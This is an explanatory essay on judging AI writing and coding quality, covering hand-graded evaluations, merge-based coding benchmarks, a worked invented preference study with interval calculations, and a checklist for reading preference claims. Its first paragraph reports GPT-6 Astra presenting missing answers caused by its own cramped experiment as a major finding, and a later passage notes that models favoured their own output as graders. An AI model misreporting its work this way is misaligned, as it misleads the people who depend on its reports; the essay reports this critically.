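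In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. They treat 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or returned every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about the models. A reader comparing two such reports might well vote for the one with the striking finding.

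The next round, in November, showed how much hand grades can differ from benchmark scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, so the index would not have helped someone choose between them for this kind of work. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to use them as graders.

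The gap warrants some caution. If the November round was about as small as October's, a model that went from full marks to zero on one task would lose about nine points. The standard belongs to one organisation, and its employees were grading AI that might replace them. Hong and colleagues also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt and Epoch now partly automates it. That is sensible, but the average then leaves out work the models have mastered, so scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable.

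Programming has a more widely shared standard. Many people contribute code to an open-source project, and a maintainer decides which changes to merge into the project. Automated tests are a poor substitute for that decision. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The changes came from AI agents of 2024 and 2025, which, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

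*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that tests whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. Maintainers write criteria in advance, covering such things as correctness and the project's conventions, instead of reading every answer. Some criteria are blocking, and a change that fails one of these scores zero, however well it does on the rest. This prevents points for neatness from making up for a fatal mistake, as they can in ordinary rubrics.

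Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard and made the requests less complete. Some criteria now cover what a careful programmer would do without being told. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the model should fix both. The table gives the scores of some leading models at launch.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
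|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |

The stricter version widened the gaps between the models. SWE-2 had been less than five points behind the leader and is now more than 21 behind. Anthropic has since reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

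This kind of test is slow to make: more than 20 developers each spent over 40 hours on every task they wrote. Even then, the standard isn't perfect. For 80% of the tasks, Cognition's model solution differs from the code that the project had accepted, partly because checks kept finding faults in that code, including a security hole that a maintainer had let through. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which reviews the earlier version, labels that version "Not enough info", so outsiders can't yet vouch for it.

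### Why fiction has no maintainer

A software maintainer needs new code to fit an existing program, and will have to repair the damage if it doesn't. A change that deletes users' files is wrong whoever reviews it. But a magazine editor's rejection is weak evidence that a story is bad, because the editor may reject a good story when the last issue had two about grief, and another magazine may publish it the next month.

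Fiction also has no reliable blocking criteria. "The narrator must not contradict himself" would block a story whose narrator is lying, and "The reader must be able to tell who is speaking" would have blocked a good deal of twentieth-century fiction. Any criterion strict enough to give a zero would sometimes give it to the best story submitted, and a criterion with enough exceptions to avoid this would depend on the editor's judgment again.

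Commissioned writing comes closer to having a pass-or-fail test. Someone who asks for a 400-word bedtime story for a nervous five-year-old can say whether they would read it aloud tonight. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, including video and graphic design, uses a similar standard. Human judges compare each AI product with one that a paid professional made for the same brief, and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best AI agent when the test began.

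Evaluators of fiction can also use a fixed opponent, by comparing two models' stories with the same set of published stories. The results show how far both models are from professional work, as well as which is ahead. An editor could also rate how much work each story would need before publication, from none to a complete rewrite. These ratings would still be opinions, but they would be about a decision editors make regularly.

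### One evaluation from start to finish

In this invented example, a company wants to know which of two models, A and B, writes better short stories. The evaluator writes 60 requests, and each model writes one story per request. 120 general readers judge five pairs of stories each, which gives 600 votes, or ten per pair. Twelve novelists and editors judge ten pairs each, which gives another 120 votes, or two per pair. The judges choose the better story in each pair without seeing the models' names.

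Each general reader also sees one planted pair, in which one story's paragraphs are out of order. Seven of the 120 choose the scrambled story, which suggests that about 14 are guessing. If guessers split their votes evenly, they pull A's share slightly towards 50%. Leaving them out would raise a result of 58% only to about 59%, so the evaluator keeps everyone.

A's stories tend to be longer and use more formatting, so the evaluator also estimates A's win rate at equal length and format. Two weeks later, all the general readers reread their five pairs and vote again.

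| Measure | Votes | A's share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General readers, first vote | 600 | 58% | 54% to 62% |
| The same votes, adjusted for length and format | 600 | 52% | 48% to 56% or wider |
| General readers, after rereading | 600 | 49% | 45% to 53% |
| Experts | 120 | 42% | 33% to 51% |

Before the adjustment for length, general readers clearly preferred A, since the whole interval is above 50%. The adjusted figure of 52% doesn't establish that A leads or that the models are equal, especially as adjusting widens the interval. If A's true share at equal length were 55%, a result of 52% would be unsurprising.

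The experts' interval just reaches 50%, so their votes alone don't prove that they prefer B. They do show that experts and general readers differ. The gap between 58% and 42% is 16 points, and its margin of error comes from combining the two groups' errors:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{600} + \frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{120}} \approx 0.097$$

The gap is therefore between about 6 and 26 points. We can be confident that two groups disagree even when we are unsure whether one of them has any preference.

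The change after rereading needs a different calculation because the same people voted twice. A went from 348 votes to 294. Suppose that 114 votes moved from A to B and 60 moved from B to A. The drop of 54 votes is 9 points, with an interval of about 5 to 13 points, so it is also unlikely to be due to chance. The other 426 votes, or 71%, stayed the same. If readers had clicked at random the second time, only about half of the votes would have matched, so careless clicking doesn't explain the result.

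These intervals are a little too narrow, because ten votes on the same two stories aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. If raters have a kappa of $\kappa$ and each pair gets $m$ votes, the margin of error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\kappa}$$

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon found agreement of 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among experts in their first round, which gives factors of 1.31 and 1.19. The general readers' interval becomes 53% to 63%, and the gap between the groups becomes 4 to 28 points. Neither conclusion changes. With five pairs of stories and 120 votes on each, the factor for general readers would be 3.2, and A's lead would be within the margin of error.

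An honest evaluator could publish this:

> General readers chose A's stories over B's 58% of the time on first reading (95% interval 53% to 63%). That lead disappeared when the same readers voted again two weeks later (49%), and we could not confirm it after adjusting for length and formatting (52%). Experts chose A 42% of the time, clearly less often than general readers did. A therefore makes a better first impression on general readers, but we found no good evidence that it writes better stories.

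A single pooled figure would have hidden all this. A won 348 votes from general readers and 50 from experts, or 55% of the 720 votes, with an interval of 52% to 59%. The company could truthfully announce a statistically significant win for A, worth about 37 points on Arena's scale. But the 55% depends on how many people of each kind the evaluator hired. With 600 expert votes, 120 general-reader votes and the same tastes, A's share would have been 45%, with an interval of 41% to 48%, and the company would have announced a significant win for B.

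The company may still be right to choose A. If people read each story in its app only once, the first vote is close to what the company needs to know. A publisher that wants people to keep the book should pay more attention to the second vote and to the experts.

### Reading someone else's result

Most people see preference results as a single line in an announcement, such as "readers preferred our model's stories 55% of the time". The questions below start with those where a bad answer would most undermine such a claim, so a reader can often stop early.

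1. **What exactly did the raters compare?** Check that the tested model is the one on offer, and whether the company picked it, or the samples, from a larger set. Meta's experimental Llama 4 shows how much can go wrong here.
2. **What was the question?** "Which do you like better?" supports a claim about liking. If the announcement says "better writing", somebody has changed the question after the vote.
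3. **Who voted, and did they have a stake?** Look for how the raters were recruited, and whether they were judging replies about their own work or opinions. If there were several groups, look for separate results.
4. **How many different texts were there?** A test with 86,000 voters and five pairs of passages is mostly a test of those five pairs.
5. **How big is the lead, and what is the interval?** Convert points to a win rate. Ten points on Arena's scale is a win rate of about 51.4%, which few users would notice.
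6. **Did the winner have an obvious advantage that isn't quality?** It may have been longer, more heavily formatted, easier or more flattering. An adjusted result is useful here, as long as the unadjusted one appears beside it.
7. **Did anyone check the votes against something else?** Experts, a second reading, later use or a working standard would all do. If a check disagreed with the votes, find out what the publisher did about it.

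An announcement that leaves all of these questions unanswered is still evidence of which outputs some people chose, but it is not a reason to switch models. Readers would learn more by trying both models on a few of their own requests, with the names hidden, and reviewing the outputs again the following week.
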